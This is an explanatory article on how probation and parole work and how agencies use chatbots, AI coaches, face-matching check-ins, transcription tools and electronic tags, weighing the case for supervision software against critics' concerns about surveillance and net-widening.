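# Conversational AI in probation and parole supervision

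## How people are supervised in the community

Community supervision means living outside prison under conditions that a court or parole authority sets. Probation and parole are its best-known forms. Agencies have used ankle tags for decades to check where people are, and many now have people report in through phone apps. Some have added chatbots and AI coaches. Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether such tools prevent crime or mainly catch people breaking rules. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how supervision ordinarily works, which is mostly through meetings, rules and paperwork.

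Probation is a sentence that a person serves in the community, usually instead of going to prison. Parole is release from prison before a sentence ends, with an officer supervising the person for the remainder. In England and Wales, a court can impose a community order, or suspend a prison sentence and attach requirements to it. People who leave prison partway through a sentence are released "on licence".

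At the end of 2024, 3,681,900 adults in the United States, about one in 73, were on probation or parole, according to Kaeble's *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (2026), written for the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. Of these, 3,030,500 were on probation. The total has fallen by 24% since 2014, but far more people are still under supervision than in prison. About two-thirds of all people under correctional control are on probation or parole, according to *Probation and parole trends by state* (2026) by the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that compiles official data.

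The probation caseload in England and Wales was 241,119 on 30 June 2026, according to the probation tables in the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management*. This includes 79,237 people still in prison, whose officers are planning for their release, so about 162,000 were living outside prison. The Ministry changed how it processes the data at the start of 2026, which makes comparison with earlier years unreliable.

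### Conditions and officers

Supervision conditions are similar across jurisdictions. A person must report to an officer at set times, live at an approved address, commit no new crime and ask permission before moving or travelling. Courts and parole authorities add other conditions to fit the case, such as a curfew, drug tests, a treatment course, unpaid work or a ban on contacting a victim. Breaking a condition without being charged with a new crime is a technical violation. Examples include missing an appointment and coming home forty minutes after curfew.

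The officer has to enforce the conditions and report breaches, but also help the person find a treatment place, sort out housing or talk through a bad week. These two roles conflict in ordinary conversation. If a man on parole tells his officer that he used heroin at the weekend, he may be looking for help, but he has also admitted to a violation. What happens next depends a good deal on the officer.

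Supervision also depends on how much time officers have. CJTTEC's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Corrections*, a brief from about 2020 by a consortium that assesses criminal justice technology, quotes a RAND report that attributed the field's turn to technology to "increasing caseloads with diminishing resources". The number of Americans under supervision has fallen since then, but the effect on each officer's caseload depends on staffing. In England and Wales, HM Prison and Probation Service (2026) counted the equivalent of 22,133 full-time Probation Service staff in June 2026, or one for about every eleven people under supervision. That count covers all staff, so the average officer's caseload must be higher. Agencies also sort people by assessed risk, and officers give those in the higher bands more appointments, more tests and closer surveillance.

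### From a broken condition to prison

A broken condition leads to prison only after a series of decisions. The move from first noticing a breach to responding more strongly is called escalation. Someone first has to notice the breach, through a missed appointment, a failed drug test or an alert from a monitoring system. The officer can then let it pass, talk it over, give a warning or ask for tighter conditions. If the officer thinks the breach is serious, a formal violation report follows. In the United States, a judge or parole authority may then issue a summons or an arrest warrant, and the person may wait in jail for a hearing. After the hearing, the judge or parole authority can leave the conditions alone, tighten them, or revoke supervision, which means ending it and sending the person to custody.

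In England and Wales, people on community orders and suspended sentences who break their conditions go back to court. People on licence can be recalled, which means that officials revoke the licence and have the police return them to prison, with any review coming afterwards. Since 31 March 2026, most people recalled from standard fixed-length sentences spend 56 days in prison, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). Before then, many served 14 or 28 days.

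Most people finish supervision successfully. In the United States, 58% of people who left probation in 2024 and 62% of those who left parole had completed it, counting only exits of known type (Kaeble). In England and Wales, 73% of the community orders that ended in early 2026 did so successfully.

### How many people go to prison for technical violations

The American supervision surveys do not count technical violations separately. The closest figures in Kaeble are for people who left supervision for custody in 2024. Of those on parole, 56,530 returned to custody after a revocation and 26,950 with a new sentence. Of those on probation, 77,970 entered custody under their existing sentence and 50,500 under a new one.

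The people without a new sentence total about 134,500, but not all of them are technical violators, because an agency can revoke someone over a new crime without waiting for a conviction. The total also misses some technical violators, because 25% of parole exits and 39% of probation exits have no type on record. People who spend a few days in jail as a sanction and then resume supervision are not counted as exits at all. Recording practices also differ. The federal system recorded 17,270 returns to custody from parole as revocations and none as new sentences.

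England and Wales publish reasons for recall, which help to estimate how many people are recalled for technical violations. Thompson and Jones (2026), in *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding*, reported 52,716 recalls in the year to June 2026. For the 13,193 recalls between January and March, the Ministry of Justice lists non-compliance in 73% of cases, failure to keep in touch in 38%, failure to live at the approved address in 24% and a charge of further offending in 22%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most recalls have several reasons. Pact (2026), a prison charity, gives the number with a further charge as 2,891, which leaves about 10,300 recalls, or 78%, with no new charge among the reasons. This is the best available estimate for technical violations, though some of those people will have been suspected of a crime that had not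 yet led to a charge.

Campaigners often put the point more starkly. The Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released in the first half* (2026) compares 12,338 recalls with 12,278 releases in April to June, and the League's spokesman describes people going back "not for committing new offences but for breaching onerous licence conditions". That description fits most recalled people, but not the fifth or so with new charges. The comparison with releases is also weaker than it looks, because the release count leaves out most people who are released again after a recall, according to the definition in the prison tables of the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). Someone who is released, recalled twice for short periods and released again each time can add two to the recalls and only one to the releases.

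Recalls have still risen over the long run. Pact found 19 recalls for every 100 releases in the spring of 2012 and 101.6 in early 2026, a period in which recalls more than tripled and releases fell by 40%. The Ministry of Justice links the recent part of the rise to changes in the rules, so behaviour may not explain much of it. It says that earlier release puts more people on licence, and that short fixed-term recalls soon return them to licence, where officials can recall them again.

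### Why one failure rate is not enough

Recall figures can therefore change even when people's conduct has not, which is one reason to distinguish between reoffending, technical violations and reincarceration. Reoffending means committing a new crime. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they count arrests, charges, convictions or prison sentences, each of which gives a different number. The number of technical violations depends on what people do, how many conditions they have and how closely they are monitored. Reincarceration can follow a new crime or a technical violation, and it also depends on the decisions of officers, judges and ministers.

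A hypothetical example shows the problem with merging new arrests and technical violations into one measure. Of 100 people on parole under ordinary supervision, police arrest 30 for new crimes, and another 10 go back to prison for technical violations alone. Of 100 people on parole with GPS tags, police arrest 25 for new crimes, and another 25 go back for technical violations alone. The tags look like a success if a study counts only arrests, but a mistake if it uses the combined failure rate, which rises from 40% to 50%. Even the drop in arrests is ambiguous, because 15 more people in the tagged group went back to prison for technical violations and so had less time in the community when they could be arrested.

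### What tags can and cannot detect

Electronic monitoring tracks a person's presence or location, usually with an ankle tag. In the older kind, which uses radio frequency, the tag sends a short-range coded signal at frequent intervals to a receiver in the person's home. An installer sets the range to cover the dwelling. If the receiver loses the signal during curfew hours for longer than a set grace period, it reports an absence to a monitoring centre. Sensors in the tag detect attempts to cut or remove it.

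A radio-frequency tag can show that the wearer is at home, provided he is still wearing it. It can't show what he does there or who he is with. Once he is out of range, it can't show whether he is at work or outside a victim's house. Thick walls or large metal objects can also block the signal, so that the equipment records him as absent when he is at home.

A GPS tag calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites and sends it to the monitoring centre over the mobile phone network. Software compares each position with a map where the agency has marked exclusion zones, such as the streets around a victim's home, and places where the person must be at certain hours. The tag therefore provides a record of the person's movements, which a radio-frequency tag cannot. But satellite signals are weak indoors and underground, and they bounce off tall buildings, so a recorded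 position can drift across a street and over the edge of a zone. The wearer also has to charge the battery, often every day, and the data arrive late where there is no mobile coverage.

Neither device detects a crime. A GPS trail can place someone near a burglary at the right time, but it does not show what they did there, and riding a bus through an exclusion zone leaves much the same trace as visiting it deliberately. Detecting alcohol use requires a different sensor.

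When the data cross a threshold, the system alerts staff that something may be wrong. An alert with no real problem behind it is a false alert. Jenkins (2026), a practitioner, writes in *How AI Influences Community Supervision Practices* that alerts often come with limited context, and that agencies tend to set thresholds when they install a system and may seldom revisit them. The output still goes into case notes, violation reports and recommendations to revoke probation or parole. His article is an overview, so it establishes that this happens but not how often.

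### From reminders to agents

Electronic tags record where a person is. The software that agencies have added since then increasingly processes what people say. The different kinds are easiest to describe in order of how much of the officer's work they take over.

1. A reminder only sends information out. A text message the evening before gives the time and place of an appointment. Automatic reminders are in use, and CJTTEC was already describing them around 2020.
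2. An identity check confirms who is reporting. At nine in the evening an app asks for a photograph, compares it with one on file and attaches the phone's location. Jenkins lists biometric checks and smartphone reporting among current tools.
3. A fixed questionnaire puts the same questions to everyone: have you moved, have you changed jobs, have you had contact with the police? The person picks or types an answer, and the officer reads it later. Apps with this function are also in use.
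4. A scripted chatbot chooses its next message by rules that someone wrote in advance. CJTTEC's *Chatbots in the Criminal Justice System*, from about 2021, describes one that a Louisiana probation department set up in three weeks during the pandemic, when it was struggling to follow up with more than 500 people on probation for substance abuse. Each week it texted the question "Are you ok?" Anyone who answered no received a number to call, and the probation officer received a notification.
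5. A language-model coach composes its replies afresh, using software trained on large amounts of text. Someone writes at midnight, in his own words, that he is about to lose his room, and the coach helps him plan what to tell the landlord. Some agencies now use AI coaches.
6. A supervision agent can also record, flag or act on what the person says. He mentions sleeping at his cousin's; the agent compares this with his approved address, sends the officer an alert and brings forward his next appointment. This is best treated as a proposal. Neither Jenkins nor CJTTEC describes a conversational system with such powers in supervision, and Jenkins is clear that officers still make the decisions.

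An automated check-in is a required report that a person makes to a machine instead of an officer. It can use an identity check, a questionnaire or a chatbot.

This order hides the fact that how well software handles language is separate from how much power it has over a person. The Louisiana chatbot could process only a yes or a no, yet a no went straight to an officer. A coach might hold a long and subtle conversation and pass nothing on to anyone. An agency could turn that coach into an agent by connecting the conversations to the case file, without a better language model, and the person using it might see no difference on the screen.

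## The case for conversational software, as monitor and as coach

Supporters of conversational software in probation and parole want it for two jobs. Some point out that there are too few officers, and that software could check on lower-risk people while staff concentrate on everyone else. Others want a coach that a person can turn to between appointments, even when the office is closed. Both groups often praise the same products and talk about freeing officers to build relationships, but they disagree about whether the software should report to the officer.

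### Too few officers

In March 2025 the Probation Service in England and Wales had 5,636 full-time equivalent Probation Officers, 79% of its target, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). It was about 1,500 officers short. In a written statement to Parliament, *Update on Probation Delivery* (2026), ministers said that 31% of target appointments between 2023 and 2025 did not take place because workloads were unmanageable. They plan to hire more trainees and to move staff time away from lower-risk people so that those most likely to commit serious offences get the most supervision.

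Probation's workload is growing too. The Sentencing Act 2026, which followed the Independent Sentencing Review of 2025, increases the use of community sentences. The review expected its proposals to leave the service with more high-risk cases, as *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate, points out (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026). About 5,000 early releases from prison were due to begin in October 2026, and the probation officers' union complained that the plan took too little account of its members' workloads (Dunton, 2026, *Probation Service crisis is 'worse than prisons', union warns*).

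For many lower-risk people, the realistic alternative to a phone check-in is a rushed meeting or none. Kelly, a critic of the technology and former probation officer now at the charity Revolving Doors, concedes in *Remote face-scanning in probation* that far too many appointments consist of a quick hello followed by the officer doing paperwork. A man on a community order might lose half a day's pay for such a meeting. Answering the same questions on his phone in a lunch break costs both him and the service less.

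The test for this argument is also fairly modest. Its supporters need to show that lower-risk people do no worse than before and that staff use the hours they gain on people who need them more, but not that check-ins reform anyone. This affects how to read the older research on supervision by telephone and kiosk, such as the work that Manchester Metropolitan University (2019) publicised, which found no evidence of better outcomes. A finding of no improvement would be disappointing for software meant to coach people, but software meant to monitor them could still be justified by the money it saves, provided outcomes did not get worse.

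Whether check-ins save time depends on what they replace. Suppose an officer sees 20 lower-risk people for half an hour each month, ten hours in all. If check-ins replace half of those meetings and each takes five minutes to review, she saves five hours and spends 50 minutes on reviews, a net saving of about four hours. If she reviews the same check-ins but still holds all the meetings, she loses 50 minutes, plus any time spent following up with people who forgot. Companies that sell check-in software tend to leave out this calculation. SCRAM Systems, which sells a phone check-in that uses officer-written questions about health, address, work and police contact, claims that its product saves officers time and increases compliance.

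The shortage is real, but that doesn't mean software will relieve it. The share of missed appointments in England and Wales fell from 35% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, according to the same ministerial statement. Most of that fall came before the service introduced either of the tools it now hopes will help.

### Saving time on notes

One of those tools, Justice Transcribe, records meetings between officers and people under supervision but takes no part in the conversation. It turns the speech into text and drafts a structured summary for the case record. Staff began using it in October 2025, and by 14 September 2026 it had summarised over 1.5 million meetings for more than 12,000 probation officers, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, an online account of the department's AI projects.

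No other AI tool in probation has been used on this scale, so its time savings are the best available test of the capacity argument. Scottish Legal News reported in October 2026 that the National Audit Office had estimated, in a case study, that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. That is about 37 hours, or one working week, for each of 12,000 officers. The saving is worthwhile, but it is only a little over 2% of a full-time officer's hours. The service's reform programme aims to cut workloads by 25% by 2027, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Do We Want a High-Tech Future for the Probation Service?*, so most of the reduction would have to come from elsewhere.

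The estimates also depend on an uncertain figure for the time saved per meeting. According to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*, the Ministry assumes that the tool saves about ten minutes a meeting, and has called its running total an illustrative estimate that ignores differences in meeting length, working habits and the quality of the summaries. The number of meetings is more certain. Staff summarised roughly 700,000 between early June and mid-September 2026, a pace of about 2.5 million a year. Saving ten minutes on each would save some 410,000 hours a year, but if the true saving were five minutes, the total would halve. In *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), the Ministry warns readers not to treat its forecast of workload savings as observed use.

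Staff seem to like it. They gave it an average of 4.7 out of 5 in more than 63,000 in-app reviews, though the Ministry of Justice (2026) cautions that reviewing was voluntary and the ratings may not represent all users. Staff also told the National Audit Office that they wrote better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervise.

That last point matters most for the capacity argument, and it is the least certain. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues question whether time saved on notes turns into better relationships. They suggest that taking notes by hand may be part of how an officer listens, and someone has to check the machine's draft. They also report that when Hertfordshire police tried language models for drafting witness statements, the officers taking statements saved time, but disclosure officers and prosecutors got more work because they had to disclose every version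 the software produced. Nobody has shown the same effect in probation, but similar extra work could arise if a lawyer at a recall hearing asked to see the transcript behind a summary.

### A coach between meetings

The case for a coach begins with the fact that people leaving prison or starting an order may lack a room, a doctor, a bank account, or someone to ask. In *SherlockAI and the Sentencing Review*, Nicholson and Codd (2026) make this case for a chatbot that people with experience of the criminal justice system helped to found. Both are directors of the not-for-profit company behind it, so they write as supporters.

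SherlockAI builds a profile of each user from his location, offences and personal circumstances, including any trouble with drugs or alcohol. It combines this with information from legal databases, charities and local agencies, and suggests what he might do next in language that suits his reading level. Its suggestions follow a framework that treats practical steps as part of building a new identity. A visit to a housing charity, for instance, counts as something he chose to do for himself. Nicholson and Codd openly acknowledge that this isn't neutral. The designers want every reply to comply with the law and steer the user away from crime.

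Nicholson and Codd base their argument on the idea that people change when others support them and when change gets easier. They cite the old description of a probation officer's job, to "advise, assist and befriend". They also argue that a chatbot can bring people into groups where they will find company, and that some people find face-to-face contact hard to manage, including some who are neurodivergent, disabled or mentally unwell. They describe SherlockAI as a tool for help "rather than monitoring or detection". A user's profile can include details of his restrictions, which makes sense, since without them the software could send him to a job interview inside an exclusion zone. They don't describe any information passing from the conversation to an officer.

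They offer a design and a theory but no results. Better support comes from a group of experts that the government's chief scientific adviser convened in October 2024. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) records their view that there is "good evidence" for platforms, chatbots and apps that encourage self-responsibility or help with addiction. The experts said the tools add value when they support the relationship between staff and the person, not when they replace it. Their evidence came from a mix of digital tools, so extending it to a language model that composes its own replies is an inference. That inference is reasonable for a coach that works alongside an officer, but the evidence gives much less support for replacing meetings with software.

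The Ministry of Justice is trialling its own chatbot, Fred, for people on probation in London, Norfolk and North Kent. Fred answers questions about appointments, unpaid work, licence conditions and rehabilitation activities. According to the Explorer, it makes no decisions about a person's sentence and discusses nothing outside probation. The Ministry reports "very positive" early feedback but gives no figures. It quotes one person who left prison isolated, with addiction and mental health problems, and who thinks having Fred to talk to would have been "a lifeline". Fred could have told this person when their next appointment was, but it isn't meant to provide company and couldn't have done so while keeping to probation matters.

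### Whether the software reports to the officer

A hypothetical case shows how much the aims of monitoring and coaching can differ. A woman on licence messages the software at eleven at night. She has been drinking, and a former partner whom her licence forbids her to see is at the door.

As a monitor, the software can alert an officer, who may be able to prevent an assault if the alert arrives that night or the next morning. Supporters of monitoring can fairly ask why a public service would run a system that receives this message and keeps it private. As a coach, the software can help her decide whether to open the door and whom to ring, but only if she writes to it. If she knows that her officer will read the message, and that it admits to breaking a condition, she may well not send it, and then the officer learns nothing and she gets no help.

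Kelly acknowledges studies in which people disclosed things to computers much as they do to other people, and others in which users of mental health chatbots disclosed more. But she adds that those users took part voluntarily, while people on probation would be acting under a court order. This is a good objection, because people's candour with a chatbot that has no power over them is weak evidence that they would be candid with one that can report them.

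A coach could also follow a rule in between, telling the officer only that the person had used the software, or only about emergencies. The user would need to understand the rule beforehand. Reporting only emergencies would still leave hard cases. The man at the door may be an emergency, though the drinking by itself probably is not.

The capacity argument, however, depends on reporting. If software replaces an officer's check on a lower-risk person, someone has to find out when that person has lost his home or stopped answering. The coaching argument doesn't require reporting and may be stronger without it. An agency that buys one product for both purposes therefore has to decide whether the software will report, a choice the product's brochure may not mention.

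The word "nudge" helps to hide the difference between coaching and monitoring, because it covers both encouraging someone to see a doctor and getting him to report on time. According to the commentator Russell Webster's summary, the Sentencing Review recommended that technology for managing offenders use prompts from behavioural science, such as phone notifications that encourage people to attend court and rehabilitation sessions or to complete required check-ins. Nicholson and Codd also describe SherlockAI's suggestions as nudges.

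### Check in with your probation officer

England and Wales have gone furthest with official check-ins, which the UK government has described in different ways. It introduced the idea in September 2025 in a press release, *New remote face scanning tech to monitor offenders and cut crime*. A year later, the Ministry of Justice published *Check-In with your probation officer (E-Supervision)* in the public register where departments explain the algorithms they use.

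| | Press release, September 2025 | Transparency record, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People under licence conditions such as GPS tags, in four English regions | People in risk tiers D to G, presumably the lower ones |
| Relation to meetings | Extra, on top of in-person appointments | Reduces reliance on in-person appointments |
| Purpose | Surveillance, to prevent crimes before they happen | Confirming identity, with no use for "broader surveillance" |
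| Answers to questions | "Concerning answers" trigger an instant red alert | No mention of a machine assessing them |
| Staff role | Immediate intervention after an alert | Review of every check-in |

The difference in the second row determines whether the service can save time. The ministers who announced the pilot promised tougher supervision, which means more contact and more work. By 2026 the Ministry presented the check-in as a substitute for some meetings, which fits the capacity argument much better. The Explorer instead describes the check-in as a way for people to report on their wellbeing and support needs, which officers use to prepare for face-to-face meetings.

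To confirm their identity, the person records a five-second video on a phone, and the system takes a still image from it. Amazon's Rekognition software compares that image with a photograph on file and returns a pass or a fail. It also runs a liveness test, meant to catch someone holding up a picture. If the faces don't seem to match, the system notifies the officer. The officer reviews every check-in and decides whether the right person completed it.

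This division of labour is sensible for faces, because an officer who has met the man can usually see at a glance whether the software has failed to recognise him because he shaved off his beard. The officer would find it much harder to correct the software's judgement of whether an answer is "concerning", because the officer may have nothing to compare the answer with.

It is unclear from the government's 2025 announcement whether AI would judge the answers. The government said that AI would confirm identity and that concerning answers would set off an alert, but it didn't say how an answer would be identified as concerning. Kelly took the announcement to mean that AI would analyse the clips and flag concerning responses, which is a natural reading. A fixed rule could also trigger the alerts, much as the Louisiana chatbot notified an officer whenever someone answered no.

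The later evidence suggests that the service does not use AI assessment. The transparency record lists only two kinds of model, for checking liveness and for comparing faces, and the Ministry limits the tool's scope to identity. The Explorer classifies the service as "non-generative AI" and mentions only a recommendation on the image match. The service could still use a fixed rule to flag certain answers, since a record about face comparison need not describe such a rule. It passes check-in messages to Delius, the probation case system, according to the Ministry of Justice's *esupervision-and-delius*, a technical page for developers. The current service is therefore best described as an identity check with a questionnaire, and an officer reads the answers. Because it is not a chatbot, it provides little evidence of how one would behave.

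The Ministry contradicts itself within the same record about what happens to the videos. In the parts on system design and data storage, it states that it keeps both the videos and the still images in UK storage that it manages. In the part on privacy risks, it states that Amazon processes the videos and then deletes them, and that the Ministry keeps only the still images. Amazon deleting only its own copy would not explain the contradiction, because the Ministry would still have the videos as well as the stills. The first account is more likely to be right, because the Ministry also says that officers review the submitted videos, which they could hardly do if the videos had already been deleted. Neither account gives a time limit.

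The record also contains little about accuracy. The Ministry entered "N/A" under model performance. It accepts that lighting and camera position can affect the result, and that accuracy may vary between demographic groups, but it gives no error rate for any group. Staff do not report mistakes back to Amazon. The Ministry provides no formal appeal, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions about access to the service and a failed match doesn't stop anyone from using it. That reasoning is sound on access, but someone whose check-in fails is likely to worry more about whether his officer will record a missed appointment.

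The 2025 press release described a pilot in the South West, the North West, the East of England, and Kent, Surrey and Sussex, after which the government would consider a wider rollout. The service launched nationally about seven months later, in April 2026. In its roadmap for digital services, the UK government reported "strong uptake, no reported incidents" and early evidence of less administrative work. Those results cover four services launched together, including Justice Transcribe, so they can't show what the check-ins achieved. Neither the roadmap nor the transparency record contains figures on how many people completed check-ins, how often a match failed, how many answers led to action or how many meetings the service replaced. The public case for the rollout therefore rests on expected time savings and the absence of reported incidents.

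### PARCA in Travis County

PARCA (Probation And Reentry Coach Application) is an American product that its developer, Q2i, sells as a coach. The probation department in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, uses it with people on probation for domestic violence. The aim is to overcome their early resistance to treatment programmes, according to a Q2i press release (EIN Presswire, 2026).

Q2i described how PARCA works in an earlier announcement, which AI Spectrum India carried in November 2025. Q2i says the software turns a person's case plan and risk assessment into small, specific goals with links to local services. A plan that requires a treatment course might become a goal of attending Tuesday's session. The person then receives reminders, guidance and rewards for progress. The rewards are based on contingency management, in which staff reward behaviour they can verify, such as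 attendance. Neither announcement gives an example of a message or makes clear whether a person can write freely to the software and get an answer. Q2i calls PARCA "agentic AI", but the functions it lists would also fit an app that makes plans and sends reminders.

What officers get is clearer. PARCA analyses how people engage with the app, which milestones they reach and what the company calls "contextual signals", and it gives officers insights into emerging risks so that they can step in earlier. Faye Taxman, who leads the federally funded research project behind it, says that it helps officers "coach rather than just monitor". Officers still monitor people, though, and the app gives them more information for doing so, which could include an evening when someone ignores his phone.

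That design can reasonably be defended, especially with this group. Victims have a strong interest in officers knowing early when a man stops attending his programme. Officers could also use the same information to praise someone who has attended four weeks running, which they easily overlook in ordinary supervision. Whether they would do so or mostly notice the failures would depend on the department.

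Q2i reports "early observations" of better attendance, stronger engagement and more consistent compliance, but gives no numbers, comparison group or dates. A Travis County manager says that officers find the software useful, and Taxman calls it compelling, but both comments come from the company's publicity. Funding from the National Institutes of Health shows that the project has serious research behind it, and contingency management has a longer history than the app, but neither is a measurement of PARCA's effect on attendance in Austin, let alone on violence at home.

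### The Cincinnati chatbot

The University of Cincinnati's plans for Ohio went further in combining monitoring and coaching. In 2023 a team there was using a federal grant to build a chatbot for people on parole and their officers, according to the university's *UC-developed chatbot to help supervision officers, parolees*. The team trained the software on videos from the university's corrections institute that showed how officers should respond in different situations. The chatbot would handle scheduled check-ins and be available at any hour to anyone who wanted to talk.

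The chatbot would open with small talk, because people are often anxious at a first visit, and would offer information and encouragement. It would then ask screening questions and analyse the answers to identify the person's needs. Murat Ozer, who led the project, hoped people would enjoy it enough to keep talking. "It's going to be like their friend," he said. He thought some would tell it things they were too shy to tell an officer.

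Two of Ozer's colleagues were working on AI to detect deception in what users wrote or said. The chatbot would also look for risky behaviour and signs of poor mental health. If a user needed urgent attention, for example because he was suicidal, it would alert people who could respond, possibly through a centre staffed 24 hours a day.

Few would object to the suicide alert. The problem is that people would tell the chatbot more because it felt like a friend, while the same software assessed whether they were lying and whether their behaviour was risky. Ozer's team did not specify which of those assessments officers would see. If officers saw all of them, the shy man who confided in the chatbot would in effect be confiding in his officer without having chosen to.

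These were plans, and the university reported no trial of the chatbot's effects on anyone under supervision. The team hoped to release a full version to agencies the following year. But the planned chatbot comes closer to a supervision agent than PARCA or the check-in service in England and Wales.

The Independent Sentencing Review suggested an AI assistant for probation in England and Wales, drawing on both SherlockAI and the Cincinnati chatbot, according to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues. The assistant would give lower-risk people basic support, connect them with housing, work or mental health services, and write personal rehabilitation plans. It would also analyse compliance data to predict who would break their conditions. A man about to lose his room would therefore be asking for help from the same system that estimated his chances of a breach.

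## The case against extending surveillance

Critics of supervision technology developed most of their arguments about ankle tags and phone apps, so applying those arguments to a conversational agent is an inference. Critics also compare tagging with ordinary supervision or no supervision, whereas supporters usually compare it with prison.

In *Punitive Surveillance* (2022), the law professor Kate Weisburd argues that the GPS tags, phone tracking and suspicionless device searches that courts and agencies impose on people on probation and parole amount to incarceration outside prison. American courts usually treat a tag as a condition of supervision, which only has to relate reasonably to some purpose of punishment. Weisburd thinks courts should call it punishment, though she concedes that the label alone would do little to limit the use of tags.

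### Added to supervision instead of replacing prison

On James Kilgore's second day home after six years in prison, a woman from the Illinois corrections department locked a tag to his leg. His parole agent let him leave the house from six to ten in the morning on weekdays. The agency later relaxed this, but he still had to list all his movements two weeks at a time. Kilgore recalls in *Abolition Means No Digital Prisons* that people kept telling him "It's better than prison". He thought this missed the point, because he still wasn't free and had only moved to what he calls "e-carceration". The tag also came on top of a prison term and parole.

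Critics call it net-widening when agencies monitor people they would otherwise have supervised more lightly or not at all. Suppose a county buys 100 electronic tags and puts 30 on people it would have jailed and 70 on people it would not have. Those 70 people are now under closer watch, yet the county can describe all 100 tags as alternatives to custody. Kilgore, Sanders and Weisburd argue in *Carceral Surveillance and the Dangers of “Better-than-Incarceration” Reasoning* that nobody can say with confidence which people on tags would otherwise be incarcerated.

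The statistics don't show how common net-widening is. In Harris County, Texas, the number of people on pretrial monitors rose from 27 in 2019 to over 4,000 in 2021, according to Kilgore and Dolinar's *Cages Without Bars Are Widening the Net*. But jailers were trying to empty overcrowded cells during the pandemic, so many of those monitors may have replaced a cell. Kilgore and Dolinar also report that the federal government released about 40,000 people to home confinement in the same period, and for them home confinement did replace prison. Nationally, the prison population fell by about 13% after 2010 while monitoring grew, according to Truthout's *E-Carceration Is the Newest Surveillance Trend Spreading Across the Globe*, but no one knows how far it would have fallen without monitors. Weisburd is right that officials can't simply assume that monitoring replaces incarceration, but the critics'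 figures don't rule that out.

Supporters have a good case when the alternative is custody, but the advantages of surveillance over prison don't apply to people who would not have been imprisoned anyway. Latzer and Demchsak (2025) find electronic technology better than jail or prison for rehabilitation, cost, and families and communities. They concede that it is worse at preventing crime by confinement, deterring other people and delivering retribution.

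Chat software could bring more people under surveillance more easily than tags have. Each new tag needs a device and someone to fit it, whereas adding another thousand people to a chatbot might cost an agency very little. Agencies can also add functions to monitoring tools. In *Electronic Monitoring Is Not the Answer*, Kilgore (2015) opposed adding biometrics and audio recording to monitors. When the British government announced its video check-ins, the Law Gazette reported that officials might later add GPS location checks. It also quoted the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, which regards systems meant to pre-empt crime as "prone to expansion". The group was writing about digital identity schemes, so this is a general warning and not a finding about probation.

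### More rules and more ways to fail

Weisburd's team collected 247 records from 101 agencies, mostly by asking for them or filing public records requests. People on monitors had to follow between six and 58 rules, compared with about a dozen standard rules for people supervised without monitors. In Louisville, Kentucky, the rules barred them from stepping onto the porch or taking out the trash. Many agencies required people to charge their monitors for two to four hours a day, and some banned charging during sleep. Weisburd found no record that dealt with unpredictable work shifts or unreliable electricity.

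A long list of rules can produce violations even among people who try hard to comply. If someone has a 1% chance of breaking any one rule in a given month, and the breaches are independent, they have an 11% chance of at least one breach under twelve rules and a 44% chance under 58. Real rules vary much more in how likely they are to be broken, and Weisburd's lowest figure shows that a tag needn't come with a long list. Officers may also ignore some of the written rules, as she acknowledges. But most of the policies didn't explain which violations could lead to custody, and few explained how to contest one.

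People can also get into trouble without breaking any rule. In Gizmodo's *When Your Freedom Depends on an App*, a woman named Layla said a parole app called Guardian wrongly reported that she was away from home, woke her every half hour at night and sometimes failed to recognise her voice. She eventually begged her parole officer for an ankle monitor, which is supposed to be more burdensome than an app.

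Supporters reply that early notice lets an officer do something milder than starting revocation. Virginia's rules allow this. Staff there can move a person who isn't complying to stricter monitoring "in lieu of violation proceedings", according to the Virginia Department of Corrections' *Electronic Technology Supervision Programs* (2024). They can also relax the monitoring after a period of compliance. This may well keep some people out of jail, but it also means that small failures lead to closer monitoring, under which staff will notice more of them. Researchers have measured whether more people end up in prison as a result, at least for electronic tags.

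Chatbots could also be used to enforce rules that are too vague for a tag to monitor. Some of the agencies Weisburd studied require people to "abandon evil associates and ways" or maintain acceptable behaviour. If a chatbot asks a man about his weekend, he might well mention an old friend with a record, and if the chatbot reports to an officer, he can be caught breaking such a rule.

### ShadowTrack in Virginia

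ShadowTrack is a much lighter form of monitoring than a GPS tag, which makes it a useful test of these complaints. It began with voice checks over the phone, and the Office of Justice Programs' *Voice Handcuffs Monitor Offenders* (2003) described it as a cheaper alternative to incarceration and ankle bracelets. Virginia had a different reason for automating check-ins. One of its officials told the Georgia Public Policy Foundation (2011) that staff saw low-risk people less often and wanted better information about them. By then the state was using another company's phone system for about 6,500 people, and the official said contact had increased. In 2016 Virginia created a special unit for low-risk people, and that unit uses ShadowTrack.

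William Keck III was on Virginia's least restrictive level of parole. Once a month he answered questions aloud so that the app could recognise his voice, then typed answers to more questions. If the app flagged nothing, he was finished until the next month. He still found it "like being locked up again", and the app tracked every move he made, according to *The Parole App Trap* in Criminal Legal News.

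That last detail is doubtful as a description of today's system. According to Virginia's 2024 rules, voice recognition monitoring provides no record of a person's movements, although the smartphone version can check location. The practice may have changed since Keck's account appeared in 2021. He may also have assumed the worst, which would be understandable. According to the app store page for Shadowtrack Technologies' *EnrolleeApp*, the app may use a phone's location even when it isn't open. The services listed there include curfews, self-reports, sobriety, location, and voice and face recognition. Officers don't use all of them, and the person carrying the phone may not know which ones his officer has switched on.

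Low-risk people still follow a monthly routine. They answer interview questions, verify their identity with biometrics and live at an approved address, according to the Virginia Department of Corrections' *Types of Supervision*. They must report any new information to a named specialist within three days and give a week's notice before leaving the state. There is no fee. On the iPhone, 101 users have rated the app an average of 2.8 out of 5. People who rate a parole app may be unusually annoyed with it, but Owens, Alem and colleagues, in *Electronic Monitoring Smartphone Apps*, found similar complaints in reviews of other monitoring apps, which users called invasive and often dysfunctional.

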